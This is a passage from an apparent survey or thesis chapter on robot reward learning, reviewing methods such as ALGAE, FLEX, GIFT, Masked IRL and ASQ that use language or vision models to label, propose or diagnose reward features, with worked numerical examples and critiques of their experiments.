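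VLMs do worse when they have to judge a scene than when they choose among six views. *SpatiaLab* (2026) reports that they are weak on orientation, especially on how objects are stacked and which hand a tool is for. The last six PCB features require similar skills. Simple position features, however, may no longer need human labels. *Lost in Space?* (2026) found that GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models were nearly perfect at choosing the right word, such as "left" or "above", to describe how two objects in an image are positioned, while models from 2023 often chose the wrong one.

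Depth is harder, because a small object close to the camera can look the same as a large one farther away. Jaber, S N and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodimentSemantic*, asked VLMs to list all the spatial relations between objects in images of robot scenes. The models often gave plausible answers but struggled with depth and with relations that change with the viewpoint. A program had computed the correct answers from the simulator's object positions for over 60,000 moments, with no human labels. For relations that a few rules can define, labels computed from privileged information are still more reliable than a VLM's.

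A VLM's errors can also be very lopsided. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), small VLMs were asked to choose which of two images was closer to the goal. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased model would choose the second image about half the time. In four simulated robot tasks, the models chose it at least 80% of the time. If one image in each pair is always closer to the goal, a model this biased can be right at most 70% of the time.

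The method in that paper limits the damage by using the labels only as hints, in addition to a true reward for reaching the goal. It did no worse than learning from the goal reward alone, but a robot that is learning what a person wants has no true reward to rely on.

One way to catch bad labels is to check whether a network can learn them. In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use a language model to guess how each robot action changes a yes-or-no feature, for example that placing a toy in a box makes "in the box" true. These guesses label recorded demonstrations, and a network learns to predict the labels from the robot's observations, including camera images. If the network cannot fit the labels, the language model gets this feedback and revises its guess. Their system succeeded two to four times as often as methods that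 relied on the pretrained model alone, and learned three to four times faster than methods that did not use one. The check only catches labels that conflict with the data, so a feature that is easy to recognise but not the one the person meant will pass.

A person can also review labels that a model proposes. *MotorMind* (2026) used this approach for its test questions about robot scenes. The coding agent Codex proposed the questions and labels from camera images and private information from the simulator, and a human expert corrected them and replaced ambiguous images. Reviewing may be quicker than labelling from scratch, but the reviewer can only correct the errors she notices.

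The approach closest to PCB is that of Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) in *Concepts Worth Having*. They used a pretrained vision model to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar images. An expert labelled 340 images, and a statistical model predicted the labels of the others from where their embeddings lay relative to the labelled ones. The researchers used the statistical model's estimates of its own uncertainty to choose what to ask the expert next, much as PCB uses confusion queries.

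On images of simple coloured shapes, the predicted concepts scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 to 0.57 for three systems that took all their labels from VLMs. The expert's labels also gave better concepts on photographs of faces, birds and skin lesions. For birds, the score was 0.82 or 0.89, depending on which pretrained model made the embeddings, compared with 0.79 for the best VLM-based system. Like the object poses in PCB, the embedding is compact enough that a few hundred labels suffice, but it needs no simulator. The experiments involved no robots, and the concepts were visible properties such as colour and shape rather than distances or angles in space.

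Even accurate labels may not be accurate enough for planning. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports that a VLM's accuracy in judging yes-or-no facts about real robot scenes was much higher than the robot's success at planning with them, because a single wrong fact can make a plan fail. If the VLM judged each of the 11 facts in one experiment correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 11 right only 57% of the time. A reward that adds up weighted features is less sensitive to such errors, because one wrong feature changes the score without making planning impossible.

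Pretrained models reduce the number of questions a person has to answer about meanings that most people share, such as which side of a cup is the top. They help less with preferences particular to that person. A VLM can label cups as near a laptop or not according to common usage, but it can't determine whether she wants 20 cm or 30 cm of clearance. She still has to supply that information, and a few dozen well-chosen label queries around the boundary between near and not near might be enough.

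A VLM also needs a description of the feature before it can label anything, and a physical correction, such as pushing the robot's arm away from a laptop, does not provide one. With PCB, the person can label scenes by answering yes or no, without describing the feature.

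## Language models that propose the missing feature

A person can push a robot onto a path around a laptop without saying why, and a language model can often guess the reason by comparing that path with the one the robot planned. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a method called ALGAE. The person gives a few demonstrations, and the model names each missing feature and writes the code that computes it. In later systems, the person describes the problem in her own words, and the model can also repair features that are irrelevant or too narrow.

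### Comparing two paths

ALGAE looks for the features and weights that together make the demonstrations most probable. Since a feature could be almost anything, it does not search over both at once but alternates between them. Suppose the robot has only path length and height, and the person demonstrates a path around her laptop. The method then runs through these steps:

1. The planner finds the best path under the current reward, which crosses the laptop.
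2. The language model receives that path and the demonstration as lists of raw states, along with a description of the task, the objects' positions and the names of the known features. The prompt asks for the one new feature that best explains why the demonstration was better. A good answer is the hand's distance from the laptop.
3. The model writes a function that computes this feature from the raw state, and the robot adds it to its list.
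4. Maximum entropy IRL fits the weights of the longer list to the demonstrations, and the planner finds a new best path.
5. If the new path is close enough to the demonstration, the method stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2 with the new path.

The language model receives the robot's path rather than its reward weights because a path that crosses a laptop is easier to interpret than weights of (−1, 0). If two features are missing, the model should propose the second in a later round. It only proposes features, and IRL sets their weights.

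The person does not have to know which feature is missing, and she gives no traces or labels. But without a trace showing how much clearance she wants, the model has to set where the feature fades to zero.

### What ALGAE recovered

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE with GPT-4o in small grid worlds and on a simulated seven-jointed arm carrying a coffee cup. In each test the robot lacked one feature that mattered. After learning, it had to plan in new scenes where the goal or the relevant object had moved. They measured normalized reward, the score of the robot's path on the true reward, scaled so that the best path gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

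Two of the comparison methods used the language model without the loop. In one, the model listed every feature it thought relevant and IRL set the weights, and in the other the model chose the weights too. Another method learned from the raw state, and the last picked paths at random. These are the average scores when the goal had moved:

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists features | Model lists features and weights | Raw state | Random path |
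|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove (grid) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Lava (grid) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Water (grid) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Laptop (arm) | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Table (arm) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Cup angle (arm) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Person (arm) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Learning from the raw state did no better than picking at random. Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE beat the comparisons on every feature, but it did not on the person feature. The model that chose its own weights scored 0.67 there, and ALGAE scored 0.66. When the person had moved, both scored 0.53. Random paths score about 0.38 on the arm, so 0.66 is less than halfway from random to perfect. The arm results use three random seeds, with standard errors of up to 0.12 for ALGAE, and its advantage is clear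 mainly for the laptop.

Without the loop, the model listed many irrelevant features. ALGAE avoids most of these because it adds one feature at a time and stops when the features explain the demonstrations.

They also ran tests with two missing features: water and a dinosaur in one grid, and the laptop and cup angle on the arm. ALGAE's score rose from round to round as it found the features, while the scores of the two methods without a loop did not change.

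The last experiments used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. It had to approach a watering can, hold the can at the right height above a plant pot, and carry a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. A person gave three demonstrations of each task by remote control, and software found the objects in the robot's camera images. ALGAE again did better than the model that chose features and weights by itself, and by a wider margin than in simulation. In the cluttered room, that model included the robot's position relative to every object. The tests were small, with three scenes per task and paths of only five states. The researchers also restricted the robot to safe poses, which limited how badly any method could do.

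### Knowing when nothing is missing

ALGAE decides when to stop by measuring how close the robot's path is to the demonstration. In their simulations, Peng and colleagues measured this with the true features, including the one the robot lacked. A deployed robot couldn't do the same because it doesn't have all the true features.

The features the robot already has are a poor substitute. Because maximum entropy IRL matches the demonstrated feature totals, differences between the demonstrations and the learned behavior on those features tend to disappear whether or not another feature is missing. For example, if two paths have the same length and height, but one passes over the laptop and the other stays on the far side of the table, the distance between them measured on length and height is zero. If the true features also include closeness to the laptop, with totals of 2.0 for the first path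 and 0.5 for the second, the distance is 1.5.

Comparing the raw positions would show a difference, but it would also flag differences that don't matter to the person, such as passing a lamp on the left instead of the right, and each false flag would prompt the model for another feature. Peng and colleagues call a person's judgement the ideal test and leave it to future work. The confidence estimate β̂ is another candidate, but it has the errors already described. Peng and colleagues claim in their abstract that ALGAE can recognize missing features "without any human input", but in the experiments this relied on the researchers' knowledge of the true features.

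### Lists that are too long and features that are too narrow

ALGAE can only add features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) presents FLEX, a system that also removes irrelevant features and broadens narrow ones.

An irrelevant feature does harm when it happens to vary with a relevant one. Suppose an empty bowl stood beside the laptop in every demonstration, and the robot has a feature for closeness to each. The two features have the same total on every path, so IRL cannot distinguish them, and if their weights start equal, they stay equal. Each gets a weight of −0.375, instead of the laptop getting −0.75. Now someone moves the bowl onto the path around the laptop. That path is penalized for passing the bowl as much as the path over the laptop is penalized for passing the laptop. The path over the laptop is shorter, so the robot carries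 coffee over the laptop.

As with feature traces, a narrow feature fails when the scene changes. For example, a robot that has learned to avoid only the laptop will still carry coffee over a phone beside it.

### One correction, three edits

FLEX works from corrections in ordinary language. Suppose the robot has a feature for closeness to a bowl, and a person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The system sends GPT-4o that correction, any earlier ones, a description of the scene and the names of the current features. The system makes its edits in a fixed order.

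In ADD, which comes first, the language model judges whether the current features cover the correction. A bowl feature does not, so the model proposes distance from the laptop as a new feature and writes the code to compute it.

GENERALIZE then prompts the language model to identify the purpose behind the correction, which here is to protect electronics from liquid, and to decide whether any feature should cover more objects for that reason. The model may only use properties in the scene description. In the researchers' example, the laptop is described as rectangular, metal and electronic, and the phone as lightweight, metal and electronic. The objects share two properties, but only "electronic" fits the purpose. A new function that measures closeness to every electronic object replaces the laptop function.

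MASK runs last, so the model evaluates each feature separately and in its final form. It returns 1 if the robot needs the feature to compute the reward and 0 if it does not. The bowl gets 0 and is removed from the list.

The words determine only which features the robot uses, and the robot still needs demonstrations to set their weights by IRL. The method assumes that a correction doesn't indicate how much a feature matters, so it ignores that part of a sentence like "Stay even further away from the laptop".

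Broadening a feature can also weaken it. The example function that the researchers give the model to imitate averages closeness over all matching objects. Suppose the robot learned a weight of −0.75 when the laptop was the only device on the table. Another table holds the laptop and three other devices that are far from either path. Averaging over four devices cuts the closeness total from 2.0 to 0.5 for the path over the laptop and from 0.5 to 0.125 for the path around it. The path over the laptop now scores −1.375 and the path around it −1.394, so the robot goes over the laptop. New demonstrations on that table would let IRL make the weight more negative, but the robot might carry coffee over the laptop before it gets them.

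### A yes-or-no judgement in place of a statistical test

FLEX detects a missing feature by asking the language model whether the current features are sufficient. Unlike estimating β, this requires no record of explainable and unexplainable pushes for calibration, and one sentence of feedback may be enough. A sentence about a laptop also identifies what is missing, which a low β̂ never does.

However, the language model answers only yes or no, so a designer has no threshold like ε to adjust. The answer also doesn't grade each known feature, whereas the separate β values of Merker and colleagues show how consistently the demonstrations reflect each one. The model judges features by their names and doesn't test their values against anything the person did. If the function behind "laptop_avoidance" contains a bug, the name still appears to cover the correction, so the robot may keep crossing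 over the laptop without getting a new feature.

The researchers tested each edit alone 105 times, on seven grid scenarios with 15 random seeds each. ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6% of runs, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would contain at least one. The ADD rate includes both wrong judgements and wrong features, so it does not show how reliable the yes-or-no answer is by itself. The nine ADD errors could also all come from one scenario that the model usually gets wrong.

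Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer would help if the errors were random. With an error rate of 8.6%, three independent answers would give a wrong majority about 2% of the time. But if the model consistently misreads a certain kind of sentence, all three answers will be wrong.

The two detectors could work together. β̂ can respond to a push without words, and when β̂ is low, the robot could ask the person what was wrong. FLEX instead relies on the person to notice the problem and write about it.

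### Seven scenarios and five stages

The grid scenarios cover every combination of the three edits. In the kitchen version, the robot should avoid a stove and a kettle but not a fridge, and the correction is "Don't burn yourself on the stove". The table gives the average normalized reward.

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | List everything, then mask | One free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
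| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add, generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add, mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask, generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's own edits, so a method that can only add features was bound to do worse than FLEX in most of them. The last column is a fairer test, because there the same model received the same kind of correction but rewrote the feature list in a single step. Its scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, with the lowest in the simplest case. Dividing the job into steps made the model much more dependable. ALGAE's 0.95 in the mask scenario suggests that one unnecessary feature on an otherwise correct list does little harm in these grids.

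On a simulated Franka arm, the researchers tested sequences of five corrections, each starting from the features that the previous one left behind. The arm carried coffee near electronics, a lit candle near things that burn, or a bowling ball near things that break. The coffee sequence goes as follows:

1. The only object is a bowl. The person wrongly thinks it matters and says "Go near the bowl", so the robot adds a bowl feature.
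2. A laptop appears. She says "Don't spill on my laptop", and the robot adds a laptop feature.
3. The bowl and the laptop overlap, and the bowl feature pulls the cup towards both. She says "Wait, ignore the bowl now", and the robot masks the bowl.
4. A phone overlaps with the laptop. The robot avoids both, although it has no feature for the phone, so she approves.
5. The laptop is gone and only the phone remains. She says "Don't spill on my phone too", and the robot broadens its feature to all electronics.

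In the fourth stage, she could not tell from anything the robot does that a feature is wrong. A β estimate would not reveal the error either, since the laptop feature fully explains her approval. The error shows only in a scene where the phone and laptop are apart, so someone who always keeps them together may never discover it.

FLEX reached a high reward after one or two corrections and kept it through later stages, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. It often reached that reward before the five-stage sequence required the broader feature. In the paper's opening example, FLEX also broadens the laptop feature after one sentence, though the sequence doesn't require this until the phone appears. Broadening early avoids a later correction if the user cares about all electronics. If she cares only about the laptop, the robot makes detours around her old calculator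 until she objects.

### Twelve people typing corrections

In the user study, twelve people, five of them new to robots, used FLEX, ALGAE and the method that lists every feature and then masks. They used each method on one of the three arm tasks, with five stages of correction. Participants watched the robot's current path and the goal path in a simulator, then typed what the robot should change. They rated each method on seven-point scales, and the researchers corrected the p-values for multiple comparisons.

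| Rating | FLEX against ALGAE | FLEX against listing and masking |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | p = 0.006 | p = 0.031 |
| Did not change things it should have left alone | p = 0.047 | p = 0.074 |
| Did the task well | p = 0.035 | no significant difference |

FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and for working with the person, but the differences were not significant. The researchers kept the arm in simulation because some of the other methods made it move erratically. They later combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations recorded on a real Franka arm, and FLEX learned the right reward by the end of each sequence.

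The researchers gave participants a fixed preference for each task, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed them the path that satisfied it. Ordinary people's wording seems to be good enough for FLEX, but the study did not test whether they could put their own preferences into words, or whether they would notice a fault without a correct path beside it.

### Carrying a preference to new objects

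Language models can also extend a reward to new objects without changing its features. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) used GPT-4o to compare demonstrations with reference paths, such as the shortest route, and state the person's purpose in a sentence. When the robot meets a new object, the model matches it to an object from training that plays the same role, or marks it as irrelevant. The learned reward then treats a new phone, for example, as if it were the laptop from training. FLEX's GENERALIZE edit draws on this work but writes the broader category into the feature.

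Which objects count as similar depends on the purpose. For someone packing art supplies, modelling clay is similar to a paintbrush, while a toothbrush is not, despite its closer name and shape. Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 new objects, measuring how often the learned reward picked whichever of two paths the person would prefer. GIFT did 20% better than the next best method when packing a backpack or filling a drawer, and 7% better when carrying a mug or sweeping up a spill. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking GPT-4o without stating a purpose, in which case it wrongly classified many relevant objects as irrelevant.

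The benefit depends on the language model identifying the right purpose. Amin and colleagues report that the model may state the purpose too broadly or too narrowly, and that GIFT does not estimate its own confidence or decline to answer. They ran each matching step ten times and used the most common answer, which removes only random errors. GIFT also received a written description of every object, whereas a robot in a kitchen would have to produce these descriptions itself.

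### Vague instructions

FLEX's corrections name an object, but people often leave it out. Someone who watches a robot arm swing over her table may say "Stay away". *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) had GPT-5 compare the person's demonstration with the shortest path and complete the instruction. In tests with six simple preferences and instructions such as "Stay close" or "Table", the model's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time.

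The robot then learns one reward network for many instructions, directly from 19 numbers that describe the positions and rotations in the scene. GPT-4o marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0) to the instruction. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simple, but if the model wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network could never learn to avoid it. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training:

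L = L_IRL + λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j disturbed) − r(s)|

The sum also runs over all the states in the demonstrations. It penalizes the network whenever random noise in an irrelevant number changes its reward, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The network can still use a number that the language model wrongly marked as irrelevant if the demonstrations provide enough evidence that it matters.

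Even from clear instructions, only 79% of the numbers that the model marked as relevant were relevant, although it never missed a relevant one. From the completed versions of vague instructions, it missed about 12% of the relevant numbers. With the model's marks, the penalty worked well, but setting numbers to zero worked badly. A network that received the instruction without marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach the same performance.

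The same held on a real arm, where two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Compared with using no marks, the chosen paths had 44.8% lower regret with GPT-4o's marks and 59.4% lower regret with perfect marks. GPT-4o's mistakes therefore reduced the benefit, but most of it remained.

Masked IRL names no new features, and its rewards remain inside a network that a person cannot read, whereas FLEX's features have names and code that a person could in principle check. But Masked IRL can learn from a number in its input even if no one has thought of a feature that uses it.

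### Common preferences and unusual ones

The main objection to all these methods is that a language model can predict what people usually want, but not what a particular person wants. It can guess that coffee should stay away from laptops, but not that one person's cat sleeps on the red chair. Peng and colleagues concede that ALGAE works only where the model's expectations agree with the desired behaviour. The FLEX paper reports that its method handles widely held preferences easily but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones.

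The objection is weaker where the model only names what matters and the person's behaviour sets the weights. Hwang and colleagues tested their method on preferences drawn from a set of 242, which combined wanting the cup close to or far from the table, the laptop, the person and her face with wanting it upright or tilted. Many of these are odd, such as wanting a coffee held over a laptop, but the demonstrations showed which way each preference went. "Go near the bowl", in the five-stage sequence, is also a strange request, and ADD is meant to follow it as stated.

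Common sense matters more when the person's input is ambiguous. Suppose she steers the robot around a laptop and a stack of old letters that lie together, but she wants to protect only the letters. ALGAE prompts the model for the single most likely explanation, which will probably be the laptop. That feature explains every demonstration in which the two lie together, so the path passes the test and the loop ends. A demonstration with the letters somewhere else would reveal the mistake, as would her saying "Mind my letters".

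GENERALIZE is the most exposed to error, because it extends a preference to objects the person never mentioned. "Don't spill" gives a reason that points to electronics, but "Stay away from my laptop" does not. The person might say that because the arm blocks her view of the screen, in which case the robot should also avoid blocking the television, and the phone is irrelevant. GIFT's prompt instructs the model to name categories of objects rather than the objects themselves, so the model has to turn a preference about one particular laptop into a preference about a kind of object.

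The experiments hardly test this, because they use cases most people would agree on: coffee near electronics, candles near tissues, hot stoves, lava and art supplies. ALGAE's results on the arm offer a hint, since it did best on the laptop, the most obvious hazard, and worse on the table, the cup angle and the person. But those features may be harder to write code for or to plan with. The prompt also told the model that the cup was fragile and might slip, which makes it easier to guess that the cup should stay low and upright. All the feature-naming experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer models may read a scene better, but someone will still have to tell them about the cat.

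What people tell a robot they want may not match what they would reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the two in chatbot conversations, using data from 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in an answer and then rated 29,347 answers. Things the survey never asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly linked to the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities. The mismatch may be smaller when people point out a mistake a robot has just made, because that is more concrete than filling in a survey. FLEX's study cannot measure this difference because the researchers told participants what to want.

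## Features the robot knows but was badly taught

A robot can misunderstand a person even when its feature list is complete. Suppose a person shows a robot five times how to carry coffee across her table, and the robot already has a feature for distance from her laptop. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so it passes 12 cm from the laptop on one path and 44 cm on another. The robot needs better teaching about the laptop feature, and adding a new feature would not help.

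At least four causes can make a person's behaviour look poorly explained:

| Cause | Example | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteady person | She wants the cup low, but her hand wavers | Every feature varies, but the averages over many demonstrations point to one set of weights | Estimate β for this person and collect more demonstrations |
| Missing feature | She steers around a stack of letters, for which the robot has no feature | β̂ is low under every set of weights and stays low as demonstrations accumulate | Teach the feature with traces, labels or language |
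| Underspecified feature | She cares about the laptop but is watching the cup's angle | One known feature varies widely while the others stay steady | Ask her about that feature by name |
| Feature whose importance depends on context | She avoids the stove only when it is hot | The feature is steady in some situations and varies in others | Ask her how the situation changes the feature |

Noise alone can lower the robot's confidence. When Bobu and colleagues simulated a noisy demonstration of keeping a cup close to the table, the peak of the robot's belief dropped considerably, although the robot had every feature it needed. A better estimate of the person's noise helps. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating people's reliability can badly damage the learned reward. Fitting the reliability parameter β to real data improved learning,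 even when people's mistakes were systematic.

A single β covers the whole behaviour, so the robot cannot use it to identify which of the four causes applies. Bobu and colleagues use β to decide when to ask for feature traces, so someone who had merely neglected the laptop might have to teach the robot a feature it already has.

### Indifference and inattention

Merker and colleagues deal with underspecified features in a method called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), which they published in May 2026. Their model of the person gives each feature its own β:

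P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …)

θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, and βᵢ is how consistently her demonstrations reflect it. βᵢ may be low because she was concentrating on something else, the arm is hard to guide, or the training scenes gave her little chance to show what she wanted.

The robot cannot work out θᵢ and βᵢ separately, because only their product appears in the formula. Suppose an indifferent person gives the laptop a weight of 0 and demonstrates with β = 10. A distracted person wants the cup far from the laptop, so she gives it a weight of 0.5, but her β for the laptop is 0 because she is watching the cup. The product is 0 for both. If they agree about everything else, they choose every path with the same probability. The robot could not tell them apart even after a thousand demonstrations, although only the distracted person would object if it carried coffee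 over her laptop.

The same problem affects features that people do attend to. With a single β, the robot can fix the scale by keeping θ at length 1, though only by convention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that nobody can identify β from behaviour without a known reward to calibrate it. With one β per feature, even fixing the length of θ does not determine the weights. Suppose β times the weight is 3 for laptop distance and 4 for cup uprightness. These products fit a person with β = 5 for both features and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, who cares more about the cup's angle. They fit a person with β = 3.75 for the laptop, β = 6.67 for the angle and weights of 0.8 and 0.6, who cares more about the laptop, equally well. Both sets of weights have length 1. With k features there are 2k unknowns, but the demonstrations and the fixed length give only k + 1 equations.

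More demonstrations of the same kind cannot resolve this, but asking the person to think about the laptop can, because it raises her β for that feature. If β rises to 10, the product becomes 5 for the distracted person, who now avoids the laptop, and stays at 0 for the indifferent one.

### Finding the feature to ask about

ASQ looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. Suppose the five paths pass the laptop at average distances of 12, 31, 20, 44 and 8 cm, and the cup's average heights are 10, 12, 11, 9 and 13 cm. The sample variances are 215 for laptop distance and 2.5 for height.

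These numbers are hard to interpret by themselves because some features naturally vary more than others. Merker and colleagues simulate people who attend to each possible subset of the features, with β = 80 for the features they attend to and β = 0 for the rest. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each simulated person and record how much each feature varies. This gives each feature two reference distributions, one for people who attended to it and one for people who did not, and chi-squared curves fit both well.

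The robot then compares the observed variances with the curves. Suppose a laptop variance of 215 has a likelihood of 0.001 if the person attended to the laptop and 0.004 if she did not. For height, the likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.01. If all four explanations are equally probable beforehand, the robot gets:

| What she neglected | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the laptop | 0.004 × 0.2 = 0.0008 | 76% |
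| Nothing | 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 | 19% |
| Both | 0.004 × 0.01 = 0.00004 | 4% |
| Only the height | 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | 1% |

The robot asks about the laptop. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the features vary independently, which the researchers concede is often untrue. On a jointed arm, for example, a sideways movement usually changes the height too.

The test can also miss badly taught features. Merker and colleagues count a feature as underspecified if the training scenes hardly exercise it, for example because an obstacle stands at the edge of the workspace. Such a feature barely varies, so it can look well taught. The reference curves would reveal this only if the simulations reproduced the same scenes, and even then they could show at most that the variance is uninformative.

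Features that nobody cares about, such as the distance from a fork, vary widely as well. Asking about them would waste the person's time, and each extra feature doubles the number of explanations to compare, so four features give 16 explanations and eight give 256. The researchers therefore have GPT-5.2 judge beforehand whether each feature is relevant. They ask it whether a typical person would expect a clearly undesirable outcome if the robot ignored the feature, and tell it to answer no in unclear cases. This also prevents the robot from ever asking about an unusual preference, such as keeping coffee away from a particular bowl.

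### The question and the new demonstrations

The robot's question follows a fixed template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It then asks for more demonstrations that take this feature into account. The person's attention differs between the old and new demonstrations, so the robot gives each set its own β values:

| Demonstrations | β for the laptop | β for the other features |
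|---|---|---|
| Initial | Low | High |
| New | High | Low |

Maximum entropy IRL fits one θ to both sets, choosing the weights that make them jointly most probable. If the robot treated the two sets alike, the scattered distances to the laptop in the initial set would pull the laptop's weight towards zero. The new set could also pull the other weights towards zero, because a person concentrating on the distance to the laptop may let the cup tilt.

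Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ with simulated people and a simulated seven-jointed arm carrying coffee. The four features were distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and the cup's angle. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these, followed by up to five that attended only to the features the robot named. The researchers scored the 20 test paths that the learned reward ranked highest.

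With one neglected feature, ASQ recovered the reward faster than methods that asked about random features, and came close to a version given the right feature in advance. The advantage persisted with two neglected features, but its size depended on the pair. With four irrelevant objects added and GPT-5.2 filtering them out, ASQ matched or beat the random methods in every case. The question brings little benefit in cases like neglected height, where the robot scored well from the start because paths that satisfied the other three features also happened to stay low.

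These simulations suit ASQ because the simulated people behaved exactly as its model assumes, and the reference curves came from people simulated the same way.

### Twelve people and a real Franka arm

In the user study, twelve people guided a real Franka arm carrying a mug. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the robot just asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried the mug as its current reward dictated, so participants could see what was wrong. In the third, an experimenter read out the robot's explanation, which named the feature it was uncertain about. Under each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, the person and the laptop. The robot learned from these and a fixed set of initial demonstrations.

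| Before the new demonstrations | Average change in normalized reward |
|---|---|
| Explanation naming the feature | +0.021 |
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 |

The difference between the conditions was significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001) but small on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other two conditions, the extra demonstrations left the reward slightly worse on average. The explanation always named the right feature because the researchers chose which feature to name, so the study tests whether naming the feature helps, but not whether the robot can find it.

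Much of the result depends on the weighting of old and new demonstrations. In the main comparison, the researchers applied this weighting only after an explanation, because only then did the robot have reason to believe that the person was attending to the named feature. Without the weighting, the average change after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), although the explanation condition still did slightly better. The explanation may therefore help mainly by telling the robot how to interpret the demonstrations, and do little to improve the demonstrations themselves.

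The explanation did change what people did. After hearing the feature's name, participants nearly always reported emphasising it, whereas those who had only watched the robot often picked the wrong feature. Hearing the name also made participants less careful about the other features. In the task about the person, for example, the laptop feature varied more than three times as much between participants as it did without guidance.

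Participants also interpreted the question differently. Some took uncertainty about the distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved the arm closer than they had without guidance. Others kept the arm as far away as they could. The average distance hardly changed, but the spread between participants more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.137. The researchers suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

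The explanation did not significantly reduce workload or the time participants took. Five participants preferred it, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. One who preferred watching the robot said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path.

### Choosing between two paths

Asking for more demonstrations relies on a person who has already struggled to convey the feature. Choosing between two paths is easier, and researchers had combined such choices with questions about features well before ASQ. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated car that asked people which of two paths they preferred and which feature was most responsible for their choice. Ten participants made 20 choices with the feature question and 20 without it. They then compared the two learned driving styles and preferred the one learned with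 the feature question 74% of the time.

A pilot for that study suggested that naming a feature may also make people's choices more reliable. The fitted β was 5.65 with the feature question and 1.6 without it. If two paths differ in reward by 1, people with these β values would pick the better one 99.6% and 83% of the time, respectively. Part of the difference may come from the paths themselves, because the comparisons with the feature question used paths that differed in only a few features.

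Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also drew conclusions from what people leave out. If someone says she prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape, the method assumes that the other features, such as weight, do not matter to her. It creates new training examples by swapping the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keeping her answer the same. If she names two of six features, the other four can be swapped in 15 ways, so one answer yields 16 training examples. In their study, the extra questions about features did not significantly increase participants' effort. But if she cares about weight and forgets to mention it, eight of the 15 extra examples swap the mushrooms' weights and wrongly teach the robot that weight makes no difference.

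Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the diagnosis from ASQ to choose which paths to compare. The robot starts from its belief about the weights after the demonstrations and changes it according to how well the person taught each feature:

| Feature | Belief about its weight before the first question |
|---|---|
| Well taught | What the demonstrations showed |
| Underspecified | No preference for any value |
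| Irrelevant | Close to zero |

GPT-5.2 classifies each feature as relevant or irrelevant ten times, and the more often a feature is classified as irrelevant, the more tightly the robot holds its weight near zero.

Clearing the robot's belief about an underspecified feature reduces the number of questions it needs to ask. Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that the laptop has a weight of 0 or that closeness to it has a weight of −1. It shows the person two otherwise identical paths whose closeness totals differ by 1.5. With β = 1, a person who minds the laptop picks the more distant path 82% of the time, and an indifferent person picks it half the time. If careless demonstrations have led the robot to assign 90% probability to a weight of 0, the person has to pick the more distant path five times in a row before the robot gives −1 the higher probability. If the robot starts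 with even odds, one such choice is enough, and five raise the probability of −1 to 92%.

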